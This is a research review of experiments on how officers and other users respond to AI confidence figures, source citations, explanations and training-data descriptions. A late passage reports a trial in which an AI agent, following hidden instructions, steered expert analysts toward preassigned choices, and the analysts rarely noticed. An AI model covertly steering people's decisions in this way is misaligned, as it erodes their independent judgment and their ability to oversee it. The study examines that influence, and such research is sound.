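The last row is more awkward because the officer has done nothing wrong. A figure of 60% correctly indicates that the AI may be mistaken, but the officer has no better answer. Officer and model seem likely to share errors in public services, where they often work from the same file. Shared errors are also common in forecasting, which resembles much of what these systems do. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the errors of people and language models were strongly correlated on forecasting questions and more modestly correlated in social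 science studies. The researchers changed the models' instructions to try to make them err differently, but the correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task.

Whether a confidence figure helps people to know when to trust the advice varies by task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that human and AI errors hardly overlapped on one dataset. An officer who has met the family or the jobseeker also knows things that the file leaves out, and a low figure would be most useful in those cases.

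### What people do with high and low figures

Much of this research builds on Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), in which 72 people used AI advice to predict whether a person's income was above a threshold. Participants trusted the AI's predictions more when its confidence was above 80% and less when it was below 60%, which is how people should use a confidence figure. Their decisions did not become more accurate, probably because they and the AI made mistakes on the same cases. In a follow-up with only nine participants, adding explanations had no noticeable effect.

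The confidence figures in that experiment were reasonable guides. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such figures are misleading. In the study, 184 members of the public answered 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering a puzzle alone, they saw a simulated AI system's answer and its stated confidence (high, moderate or slight), and could change their own answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles (50%), well above the 26% that people had scored alone in a pilot.

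The AI's confidence label fitted its advice on eight of the 20 puzzles, meaning that the advice was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. The label was misleading on seven puzzles, and the AI was moderately confident on the other five. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with a fitting label and by two points after advice with a misleading one.

Fregosi and colleagues report reliance as odds, which convert to the following percentages.

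| Stated confidence | Right first answer, wrong advice: final answer wrong | Wrong first answer, right advice: final answer still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 32% | 35% |
| Moderate | 7% | 59% |
| Low | 12% | 86% |

When the AI was overconfident, people abandoned a right answer in 32% of cases instead of 12%. Underconfidence did more damage, because people failed to benefit from right advice in 86% of cases instead of 35%. It probably also affected more decisions, since the puzzles were hard and most first answers were wrong, so right advice could have corrected many of them.

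Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed which confidence labels were unreliable. Part of their evidence is that participants rated advice with fitting labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). A simpler reading is that people discounted advice marked low-confidence and accepted more of the advice marked high-confidence. Usefulness ratings depended much more on the AI's stated confidence (2.48 for high and 1.87 for low).

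The comparison of 20 points with two should also be read with caution. "Calibrated" describes individual puzzles on which the label happened to match whether the advice was correct, whereas a truly calibrated system would sometimes give wrong advice with high confidence. Everyone saw both kinds of puzzle mixed together in the same order, and the puzzles may have differed in difficulty. No group worked without labels, so the experiment shows how strongly labels influence people but not whether showing them is better than omitting them.

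*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 126 online participants had to identify whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Compared with the 70% group, whose figures were calibrated, the 80% group followed wrong advice 13 percentage points more often, and the 60% group rejected correct advice 10 percentage points more often.

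Advice with calibrated confidence figures improved participants' accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 7.2 for overconfident figures and 6.5 for underconfident ones. Without advice, participants were right about 65% of the time, which implies an accuracy of roughly 77% with calibrated figures and 72% with either kind of faulty figure. All three results are above the AI's own 70%, so participants must have been right about some photographs that the AI got wrong.

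*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI system's confidence was overstated. This makes sense if people give good advice too little weight, as Fregosi's participants did when they stayed wrong in a third of cases despite correct advice marked as high-confidence. But overstating confidence also makes wrong advice more persuasive, so an agency that did this would make it harder for its officers to catch errors.

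### Can people learn to correct a faulty figure?

In the photograph experiment, only about a quarter of participants given overconfident or underconfident figures recognised them as such. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants beforehand whether the figures were too high or too low, and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks. About three quarters then recognised the error.

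Decisions hardly improved. Compared with the first experiment, people with the overconfident system followed wrong advice ten percentage points less often but rejected right advice seven points more often, and their gain in accuracy did not differ significantly. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its figures, though the answers were as good as before. The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example was an AI system that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one, so anyone who took the example literally would have corrected too much.

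People do much better with continuous feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 online participants judged 50 times whether an AI system had correctly identified the most common colour among moving dots. The colours were equally common, so the system's confidence figure was the only clue. After each judgement, participants learned whether they had been correct. Their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten with an overconfident system, and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one.

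Li and Steyvers describe this learning with the equation

log[*v*/(1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* · log[*c*/(1 − *c*)]

where *c* is the stated confidence, *v* is how accurate the person believes the AI to be, *b* is general trust and *w* is sensitivity to the figure. Participants began with a *b* of about 0.6, which means that they treated a stated 50% as roughly 65%. Those with an overconfident system learned to lower *b*, and those with an underconfident one learned to raise it. Reversing the sign of *w* was much harder. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

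This setting was close to ideal for learning. The confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone using them perfectly could have scored 97%. People also learned the correct answer within seconds, which caseworkers seldom do.

### The figure also changes people's confidence in themselves

The rule for combining confidence treats *q* and *h* as separate quantities, but seeing *q* may change a person's estimate of *h*. Li and colleagues asked 270 online participants to predict incomes in three rounds of 40 questions, with an AI system present only in the second round. The AI's confidence averaged 80%, which matched its accuracy. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own.

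During the second round, participants' average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer in the third round, when they worked without the AI. Their accuracy did not change. In the first round, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but by the third this relationship had almost disappeared (0.03). In the second round, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards its figure made their self-assessment worse. A calibrated AI system can therefore leave people less able to judge when to overrule it.

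Every participant saw the AI's figures, however, so there was no comparison group to show how confidence would have changed over the 120 questions without them. Some participants' high confidence fell and others' low confidence rose, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of imitation, but extreme averages tend to drift towards the middle anyway. The better evidence comes from feedback, which the researchers assigned at random. Among participants who learned after each question whether they had been right, confidence moved less towards the AI's.

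Another approach is to adjust the AI's confidence figures to the person using them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show that ordinary calibration is not enough for a rational person to make the best decisions. Recommendations marked 70% might be right 55% of the time when the officer has strong doubts and 85% of the time when the officer has none, so the figure is correct on average but wrong in both situations. They propose calibrating the AI separately at each level of the person's confidence. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this kind of adjustment with 703 people who played an online card game and found that it made the AI's help more useful. To use this method, an agency would have to record how confident its officers are over many cases and then find out the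 correct answer in each.

### Figures shown together with reasons

Systems often display a confidence figure next to an explanation, and the figure seems to have the larger effect. Cau and Spano combined data from 242 online participants who had approved loans or screened job candidates. Some saw a local explanation, which lists the features that mattered in that particular case, and others saw a summary of the model's general rules. All of them saw the AI's confidence.

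When the AI was right, the regression implies that people given the general rules decided correctly about 49% of the time at low confidence and 73% at high confidence. For people given local explanations, the figures were about 59% and 81%. These differences may overstate the effect of the confidence display, because AI predictions tend to have higher confidence scores on easy cases, which people also find easier. The 49% accuracy is about what guessing would give in a yes-or-no task, which suggests that the low-confidence cases were hard for people too.

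When the advice was wrong and had low confidence, local explanations reduced over-reliance among people who scored low on need for cognition (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking) and increased it among those who scored high. This result is a weak basis for tailoring displays to personality, because it rests on only 133 decisions, with a p-value of .041, and the percentages in the paper's text do not match its regression table.

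In the 288-participant loan experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), high confidence increased reliance and made the task feel less demanding. Yet participants ranked the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy as the least important part of the screen, below the loan details and the explanations. Asking officers which parts of a display influence them may therefore give a misleading answer.

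*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six displays for decisions about meals for people with diabetes. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with one of the displays as well. Over-reliance was high. When the AI was wrong, people abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had got right alone (46%). When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%).

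Accuracy improved significantly among the 18 people who saw confidence figures (p = .004). But the AI's figure alone may not explain the improvement, because the screen also showed an estimate of their own confidence, giving them both of the estimates that the rule requires people to compare. They were also seeing each question for the third time. The paper gives conflicting results for its text and visual explanations, so it is weak evidence on whether confidence figures work better than explanations.

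In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), high AI certainty made people about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions on a seven-point scale, while explanations made no difference. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, by contrast, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer, and its effect depended on the quality of the explanation. The confidence figure may matter less to a question-answering team because its members can discuss the content of an answer.

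### Words or numbers

Language models can express doubt in words such as "probably" or in percentages. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reports that earlier research found words feel more natural but numbers are less ambiguous. In its own tests, models trained to report their uncertainty did so about equally well in either form, so there is little technical reason to prefer words.

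*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people interpret "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" consistently enough for these phrases to form a standard scale, though they interpret negative phrases less precisely. Language models translate such phrases into numbers much as people do, but a model's prior estimate of whether a statement is true distorts its translation far more than a person's does. A model that has learned a general assumption about a type of claim could therefore treat "likely" in a report as stronger or weaker than the writer meant.

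Numbers are also open to interpretation. Fregosi and colleagues chose labels partly because one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence and another had treated it as medium. This evidence concerns what the expressions mean, and it does not settle whether numbers or words help people to catch more errors. An agency that replaces "80%" with "likely" could change its officers' behaviour in ways that a comprehension test would miss.

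### What officers would need

None of these experiments tested frontline officers. The closest tasks were loan approval and job screening, done by online volunteers who were not accountable to any applicant. Officers may know their own strengths better than volunteers who are new to a task, or they may have grown confident over years without being told how their cases turned out. To find out whether a confidence figure helps officers, an experiment would first have to measure their accuracy and confidence on closed cases, then compare a display with a calibrated figure to the same display without one.

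It would also have to separate advice that favours the person from advice that counts against them. High confidence usually increases acceptance, but the title of *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) states a result that runs against this. If police officers or benefit investigators react the same way, a high confidence figure could make them more likely to reject a correct warning.

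## Does it help to show where the data came from?

A low confidence figure can show an officer that a recommendation may be wrong, but not where the mistake is. Data provenance can help locate it, because it points to material outside the model that the officer can inspect. Experiments suggest that people judge AI answers fairly well when they read the source text, but that few follow a link to it, and that citations make an answer more convincing even when nobody opens them.

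### Which errors provenance can expose

For case records, provenance means showing which entries the system used, who made them and when. An officer could then notice that a recommendation depends on last year's address, or on the record of someone else with the same name. Unlike chatbot users, officers can often check an entry by asking the person concerned. In Sweden, where the agency could not verify what jobseekers entered about themselves, marking those entries as unverified would have shown caseworkers which facts to ask about. But officers can't tell from an entry's date and author whether the model gave it too much weight.

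When a system cites documents, an officer can check whether they support the claim, and often they don't. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 761,495 citations in answers from ten AI models that search the web. They found that 30.6% of the citations distorted their source and judged 27.1% of the sources unsuitable for the subject. A tool that cites only an agency's own guidelines should avoid most unsuitable sources, but it could still misstate the guidelines. It could also quote an outdated guideline accurately, and an officer who only compared the quotation with the document would miss the problem.

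A description of the training data could alert an officer that the system was trained on few people like the one in the file. The officer would still have to guess how that affects accuracy. A group that made up 2% of the Swedish network's 1.1 million profiles would supply 22,000 examples, whereas 2% of a 500-case dataset is ten people. Even a large group can get poor predictions if officials recorded its past outcomes badly. The system's measured accuracy for the group would be more useful to the officer.

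### Links that most people do not open

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 online participants hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw answers from an invented AI system that was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, and some with both.

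| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links alone improved both figures, which few other cues have done. But the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly, and without links people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Links raised *c* + *r* from 0.89 to 1.05, which is barely better than accepting advice at random. Adding an explanation to the links made people accept more right and more wrong answers. On these figures, links alone lead to more right decisions than links with an explanation only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time.

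Most participants (189 of the 308) never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may exist because more careful people clicked more.

Links also had an effect even when participants didn't open them. In their comments, 29 participants said they had gone against the AI when it gave no sources. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised participants' average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. The links were all real and mostly led to accurate information, so this experiment didn't test what happens when nearly a third of citations distort their source.

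In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave participants a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. Citations raised reported trust even when they were random, while participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. The experiment measured trust, not decisions, but it suggests that an irrelevant citation can reassure people who don't open it.

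People usually don't interact with the references a chatbot gives them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot in the study. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. People describe themselves as more diligent. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), only 39 said that they never checked answers, and reviewing the AI's sources was one of the most common methods of checking.

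Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each saw one chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Source and confidence indicators slightly changed how people perceived the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. A caseworker who never learns how a case turned out would not get that feedback.

### Source text on the same screen

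In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that people preferred excerpts tied to specific claims over bare links, because excerpts took less effort to check. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested excerpts of this kind in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 online participants to check details that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants could consult either the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, or an AI-written explanation.

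The acceptance rates in this table follow from the overall accuracy and acceptance that Irons and colleagues report.

| Participants could see | Time per correct judgement | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

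The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in how often people accepted wrong answers is far too large for that. People with the three paragraphs told right answers from wrong ones as well as people with the full article (*c* + *r* was about 1.65 for both), and faster. They were also more inclined to reject answers, especially lists and summaries, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain everything needed to confirm them.

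The comparison is somewhat unfair to explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Participants who believed they were reading an independent check had good reason to accept it. The results also exclude people who hardly looked at the material, so they show only how source text can help people who read it.

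Getting people to read the evidence was less of a problem in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). The 208 online participants judged eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty figure and two short documents that opened on the same screen. For each claim, they chose between using the verdict and doing more research. Almost two thirds (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. People would probably open fewer documents in ordinary use, because the researchers made the documents easy to open, excluded people who failed attention checks and set a fact-checking task.

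Some participants also saw a written explanation of the AI's verdict or of its uncertainty. They read less of the evidence, with 57% of those given verdict explanations and 55% of those given uncertainty explanations opening every document, compared with 83% of people given neither. Yet they did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts (39.5% with verdict explanations and 32.1% with uncertainty explanations, against 35.5% with neither). Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence protected people from misleading explanations. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show it because everyone had that access. Participants could also reject a verdict without choosing the opposite one, whereas an officer eventually has to decide the case.

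A chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the same experiment. The more often participants used the documents, the less they reported relying on the AI (a correlation of −0.29), whereas more frequent use of the explanations went with more reported reliance (0.26). These correlations come from a questionnaire, and the cause could run in either direction. Reading the documents may have exposed the AI's mistakes, but people who distrusted the AI also had more reason to read them. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

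Reported reliance correlated positively with actual acceptance of the AI's verdicts across all participants (0.43), but negatively within each of the three groups. The groups' averages were so similar that this is hardly possible, so one set of figures probably contains an error.

Participants accepted the AI's verdict in 50% of the cases where they said they had used the documents and in 64% of the other cases. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and the chapter does not separate correct verdicts from wrong ones in this comparison. The lower acceptance rate could therefore mean that participants caught more errors or that they rejected more correct verdicts.

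The study left source names off the documents so that participants' opinions of particular publishers wouldn't affect the results. Participants tried to guess the quality from the format and language instead, and some treated statistics as a sign of reliability. Officers who see a record without its author might rely on similar clues.

An explanation can also quote the evidence, which makes it easier to check. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 experienced trivia players worked in teams with AI systems. Appropriate switching, in which a team dropped its wrong answer for the AI's right one, was 12% higher when explanations cited specific clues in the question. Players could check these clues without opening another document. However, the researchers observed live matches and did not assign explanations at random, so the systems that cited clues may have been better, or may have cited them on easier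 questions.

Whether an explanation contained quotes also predicted with 70% accuracy whether players would choose it, but quotes were not among the six best predictors of a right answer. Whether the explanation was grounded in the evidence was among the six best predictors of both players' choices and right answers. Quotes alone are therefore a poor guide to whether an answer is right, and a system could learn to add them without becoming more accurate.

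### Do people notice skewed training data?

*Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) showed 27 people descriptions of the training data behind four imagined AI systems. The descriptions for bail decisions and facial expression recognition contained obvious warning signs, such as small samples and unbalanced demographics. The data for university admissions and speech recognition looked fairly balanced. On a scale from 6 to 42, median trust was 26.5 for the systems with flawed data and 31 for the other two. Participants also rated the systems with flawed data as less fair.

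The flaws always appeared with the same two systems, so some of the distrust may have been of bail algorithms and facial recognition in general. Participants were also told to read the descriptions, and they spent about half an hour on the four descriptions and questionnaires, far longer than an officer could spend on each case. Nobody used the systems' advice to make a decision, so the experiment doesn't show whether lower trust would have led people to reject the right recommendations.

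A description can also raise trust simply by being there. Five of the 27 participants saw its presence as a sign that the organisation was open. Anik and Bunt (2026) later warned in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* that explanations of training data can do well on the usual measures and still create conditions in which people overestimate their understanding and rely on the AI inappropriately.

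People are much worse at spotting an imbalance when nobody summarises the data for them. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and Shyam Sundar ran three experiments in which 769 people saw training images from a prototype system that classified facial expressions. In one version the happy faces were white and the unhappy faces were Black, and in another every face was white. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants reported no bias, and people generally began to notice bias only when the system misread Black people's expressions.

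These results are compatible with those of Anik and Bunt, whose descriptions included charts of the demographics and a list of known problems. Chen, Jang and Sundar's participants instead had to find the pattern in photographs and work out that it could affect the system. The researchers asked whether the system treated racial groups equally, so some participants may have seen the pattern without thinking it mattered. Either way, showing officers a few sample records would be a weak safeguard. Waiting for visible mistakes would not work well either, because in many public services nobody knows which predictions were wrong until months later.

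In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, Black participants were more likely to identify the bias, though often only when the unhappy faces were Black. If the same happens in public offices, a disclosure about training data could alert some officers to the bias and not others, and a person's protection would depend partly on who handled their case.

Reassuring information about data may raise trust for longer than it should. Penn State describes another study in which people trusted an AI system more after seeing that its training images had high-quality labels. When the system later showed other signs of bias, some aspects of their trust fell but others stayed high.

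### Case files and working officers

None of these experiments tested working officers or asked people to find an outdated or misattributed entry in a case file. The experiment by Irons and colleagues comes closest, because checking an extracted detail against an article resembles checking it against a file. Officers who use the Canadian tool that highlights details in foreign worker applications do something similar. Showing them the original passage beside each detail would probably help them catch mistakes in what the software picked out, but it would help less with details the software missed.

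Although a caseworker can't check a forecast itself, showing which case records it used can help them find a wrong entry. The agency could then correct the entry and run the forecast again.

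## Do trained officers defer to the advice, or follow it only when they already agree?

Unlike most participants in the display experiments, officers usually have a professional opinion about the task. A police officer has some idea of where a robber will drive, and an employment counsellor has some idea of who will struggle to find work. Findings seem to conflict on how trained people respond to AI advice when they already have a view. Dutch police officers trusted advice more when it fitted their judgement, while professional data analysts mostly went along with preferences that researchers had randomly assigned to an AI agent.

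### How much agreement matters to police officers

In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen surveyed 124 Dutch police officers online. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, each with a map showing two locations. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of the locations. The officers then chose where to go to help close off the area around the crime. Some skipped a scenario or two, so the study covers 294 decisions.

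The recommended location either matched or contradicted what officers would normally expect, based on interviews the researchers had held with police officers beforehand. Interviewees said, for instance, that cash machine robbers almost always escape by motorway in fast cars, so the location near the motorway matched expectations. Two of the four conditions also gave a short reason for the recommendation, such as that robbers often flee by motorway. Officers saw a randomly chosen condition in each scenario and rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

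| Recommended location | Average trust without a reason | Average trust with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted officers' usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Fitted officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers' trust was 0.38 points higher, about a third of a standard deviation, when the advice matched their own judgement. Giving a reason raised trust by 0.13 points, which could be chance, but the confidence interval runs up to 0.40 points, so the study doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one measured for agreement. Even unexplained advice that contradicted officers' judgement scored above the trust scale's midpoint of 4, so Selten and colleagues go too far in concluding that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

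The evidence that officers follow advice more often when they already agree with it is indirect. Selten and colleagues tested whether agreement raised trust, and then whether officers who reported more trust were more likely to choose the recommended location. Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of following the advice. Together, these estimates imply that agreement raises the odds of following by about 10% through trust, enough to move an officer from following 50% of recommendations to 52%. Agreement probably affects the choice in other ways too, since officers can pick the location they prefer without thinking about the AI at all. The analysis also leaves out a group of officers who received no recommendation, who would have been the natural comparison for measuring how far the advice changed anyone's mind.

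The interviews determined which location "fitted", so some officers will have agreed with advice that was supposed to contradict them. This would make the effect of agreement look smaller than it is. The effect could also look larger than it is, because among officers who saw unexplained advice, those whose advice fitted their judgement reported more trust in technology generally than those whose advice contradicted it. Either the advice raised that general trust, or the groups differed from the start and part of the effect is spurious.

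Selten and colleagues conclude that officers who weigh advice against their own knowledge can catch a faulty recommendation, but are unlikely to catch one that repeats their own mistakes or stereotypes. Even if a system is carefully corrected for bias, the officers whose judgement most needs correcting might not follow its advice.

### Caseworkers who change their assessments and become less certain

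Petersen's *Decision-Support Systems at the Frontline* reports that predictive information about clients directly affected how social caseworkers assessed those clients and behaved towards them. The preregistered survey experiment included 772 caseworkers in 39 Danish unemployment agencies. The effects differed between clients with simple and complex situations. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so the influence could be anything from a slight adjustment to near-total deference.

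The information also made caseworkers less certain of their own assessments in most cases, even when it confirmed them. If confirmation bias were the only influence, agreement should have made them more certain. But a caseworker may believe a prediction because it matches their view and still take it as a reminder that the client's future is uncertain. The caseworkers may also have moved towards the system's level of certainty, as the online volunteers predicting incomes did, but that would reduce their certainty only if they had started out more certain than the system appeared to be.

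### How a list of features meets a counsellor's beliefs

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability’s Gain is Optimality’s Loss?*, studied how officers agree with a system when they can see some of its reasons. Their field experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in six job centres of a European public employment agency. When someone registered as unemployed, an algorithm rated their risk of staying unemployed for at least a year as low, medium or high. A counsellor saw this rating, kept or changed it, and then rated their own confidence in the final version from 1 to 5. In three of the centres, chosen at random, counsellors also saw the six features that had contributed most to the algorithm's rating.

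The list came from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features behind it. SHAP starts from the average prediction and considers what happens as the model learns the person's features one at a time. A feature's share is

share of feature *i* = average over all orders of [prediction with *i* and the features before it − prediction with only the features before it]

Suppose, as an invented example, that the average risk is 30%. Knowing only a jobseeker's age raises the prediction to 50%, knowing only that they receive a certain benefit raises it to 40%, and knowing both raises it to 70%. Age adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 25 points. The benefit's share is 15 points. Now suppose the model also uses the number of years since the person's first job, and that this carries exactly the same information as age.

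| Feature | Share with two features | Share with three features |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 points | 11.7 points |
| Years since first job | not used | 11.7 points |
| Benefit | 15 points | 16.7 points |

The prediction is 70% in both versions, but the benefit now ranks first and age's share has fallen by more than half. Wan and colleagues warn that a protected characteristic can rank lower in this way when the model also includes features that depend on it. A counsellor checking whether age drove the rating would then find weaker signs of it, although age matters as much as before.

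The display showed counsellors only six of the 95 features the algorithm used. All six had raised the risk if the rating was high or lowered it if the rating was low, while a medium rating came with three of each. A counsellor looking at someone rated high therefore saw nothing in that person's favour, such as a recent qualification, unless they went back to the file. The list draws attention to a few facts and may lead counsellors to overlook the rest, although Wan and colleagues did not record what counsellors looked at.

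A counsellor is also likely to read the listed factors as causes. "Aged over 56" means only that this fact raised the algorithm's output, but "high risk because aged over 56" sounds as if being over 56 causes long-term unemployment. Counsellors have their own beliefs about causes, usually involving a few prominent factors. If a counsellor believes that age is the main obstacle to finding work, a list that includes "aged over 56" seems to confirm it. A list headed by an expired contract and a postcode clashes with that belief, even if the rating is the same and equally well founded.

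The effect of overlap on confidence was largest when the most different cases were compared. Wan and colleagues used a regression to find the seven features most strongly associated with counsellors' final ratings, and treated them as the counsellors' main beliefs about causes. They compared cases in which at least four of the algorithm's top six features were among those seven with cases in which none were. Showing counsellors the algorithm's list raised confidence by 0.28 points more in the high-overlap cases. When the comparison group also included cases with one or two shared features, the difference shrank to 0.03 points, which is negligible on a five-point scale. The list also tended to lower confidence when it had little in common with counsellors' beliefs, so part of the difference came from doubt about unfamiliar reasons.

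These confidence ratings matter if they affect counsellors' decisions. Two jobseekers may have the same high rating, but a counsellor who recognises the reasons for only one of them may give that person the last training place. Wan and colleagues suggest this could happen, but they did not measure whether the list changed who got help or made counsellors accept more wrong ratings.

The list can also make counsellors more confident in rejecting the algorithm's rating. Counsellors were more likely to raise the rating for people with certain features, including non-EU citizenship and nine years of schooling. Among counsellors who had raised a rating, showing the list increased confidence by 0.27 points more when it contained at least two of these features than when it contained none. The list was meant to justify the algorithm's rating, but a counsellor who thought the algorithm had given these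 features too little weight could treat them as evidence for a higher rating.

The measure of counsellors' beliefs is questionable because Wan and colleagues inferred it from ratings that counsellors gave after seeing the algorithm's. For example, one welfare benefit was strongly associated with a high final rating, yet counsellors tended to lower the algorithm's rating for people who received it. The association may have come from the algorithm, while counsellors thought the benefit should count for less. Or the algorithm may have given many recipients high ratings, leaving room only to lower them. Either way, the benefit is a doubtful example of what counsellors believed.

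The results are also less certain than the reported significance levels suggest, because the researchers assigned the list to whole job centres but calculated significance from individual cases. Six centres can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so a test based on that assignment could not produce a one-sided p-value below .05, yet most of the reported results are significant at .01. However, the effect grew as the contrast in overlap grew, which a simple difference in confidence between the centres would not explain.

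### Analysts and an agent with randomly assigned preferences

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) suggests that experts who hand work to an AI agent do not necessarily keep the important decisions for themselves, contrary to the usual assumption described in Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). In the trial, 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They had to estimate whether an advisory service had made farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, and then recommend expanding or ending it.

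Competent analysts could reasonably differ on four choices in the analysis and on the recommendation itself. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) sets out the options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Comparison | Adjust for differences in levels | Compare changes over time |
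| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue | Roll out |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time.

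This does not mean that analysts deferred 86% of the time, because they would have matched a coin flip in half of the cases anyway. Suppose the agent's preference settled a share *s* of the choices and the analysts' own views settled the rest. The two would then match in

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

of cases. For this to equal 86%, *s* must be 72%, the same as the 72-point effect that Herdagdelen and colleagues report. The agent's influence is therefore a little smaller than the headline suggests but still very large.

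The direct effect on the final recommendation was 17 points and not statistically significant (p = .069). But that recommendation depended on an estimate that the four earlier choices had already shaped. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Similarly, an officer might make the final decision about a family or jobseeker without noticing how much a system has already determined by selecting what to summarise and compare.

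The analysts rarely acknowledged this influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A public agency that treats officers' written reasons as evidence of independent judgement could have the same problem, because officers can copy the advice's reasoning as easily as its conclusion.

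Using the agent still had clear benefits. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, reports that 55% of analyses had serious flaws in method or code without AI, compared with 6% with it. Median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Someone who avoids the agent to protect their independence might therefore make worse mistakes than someone who accepts its preferences.

### Why the results look so different

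The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The police study compared trust in welcome and unwelcome advice, while the analyst trial measured how far advice changed choices. The two results are compatible, because people can trust welcome advice more and still defer to unwelcome advice. The Danish experiment also measured the effect of a system's output on assessments, and found that the output changed them.

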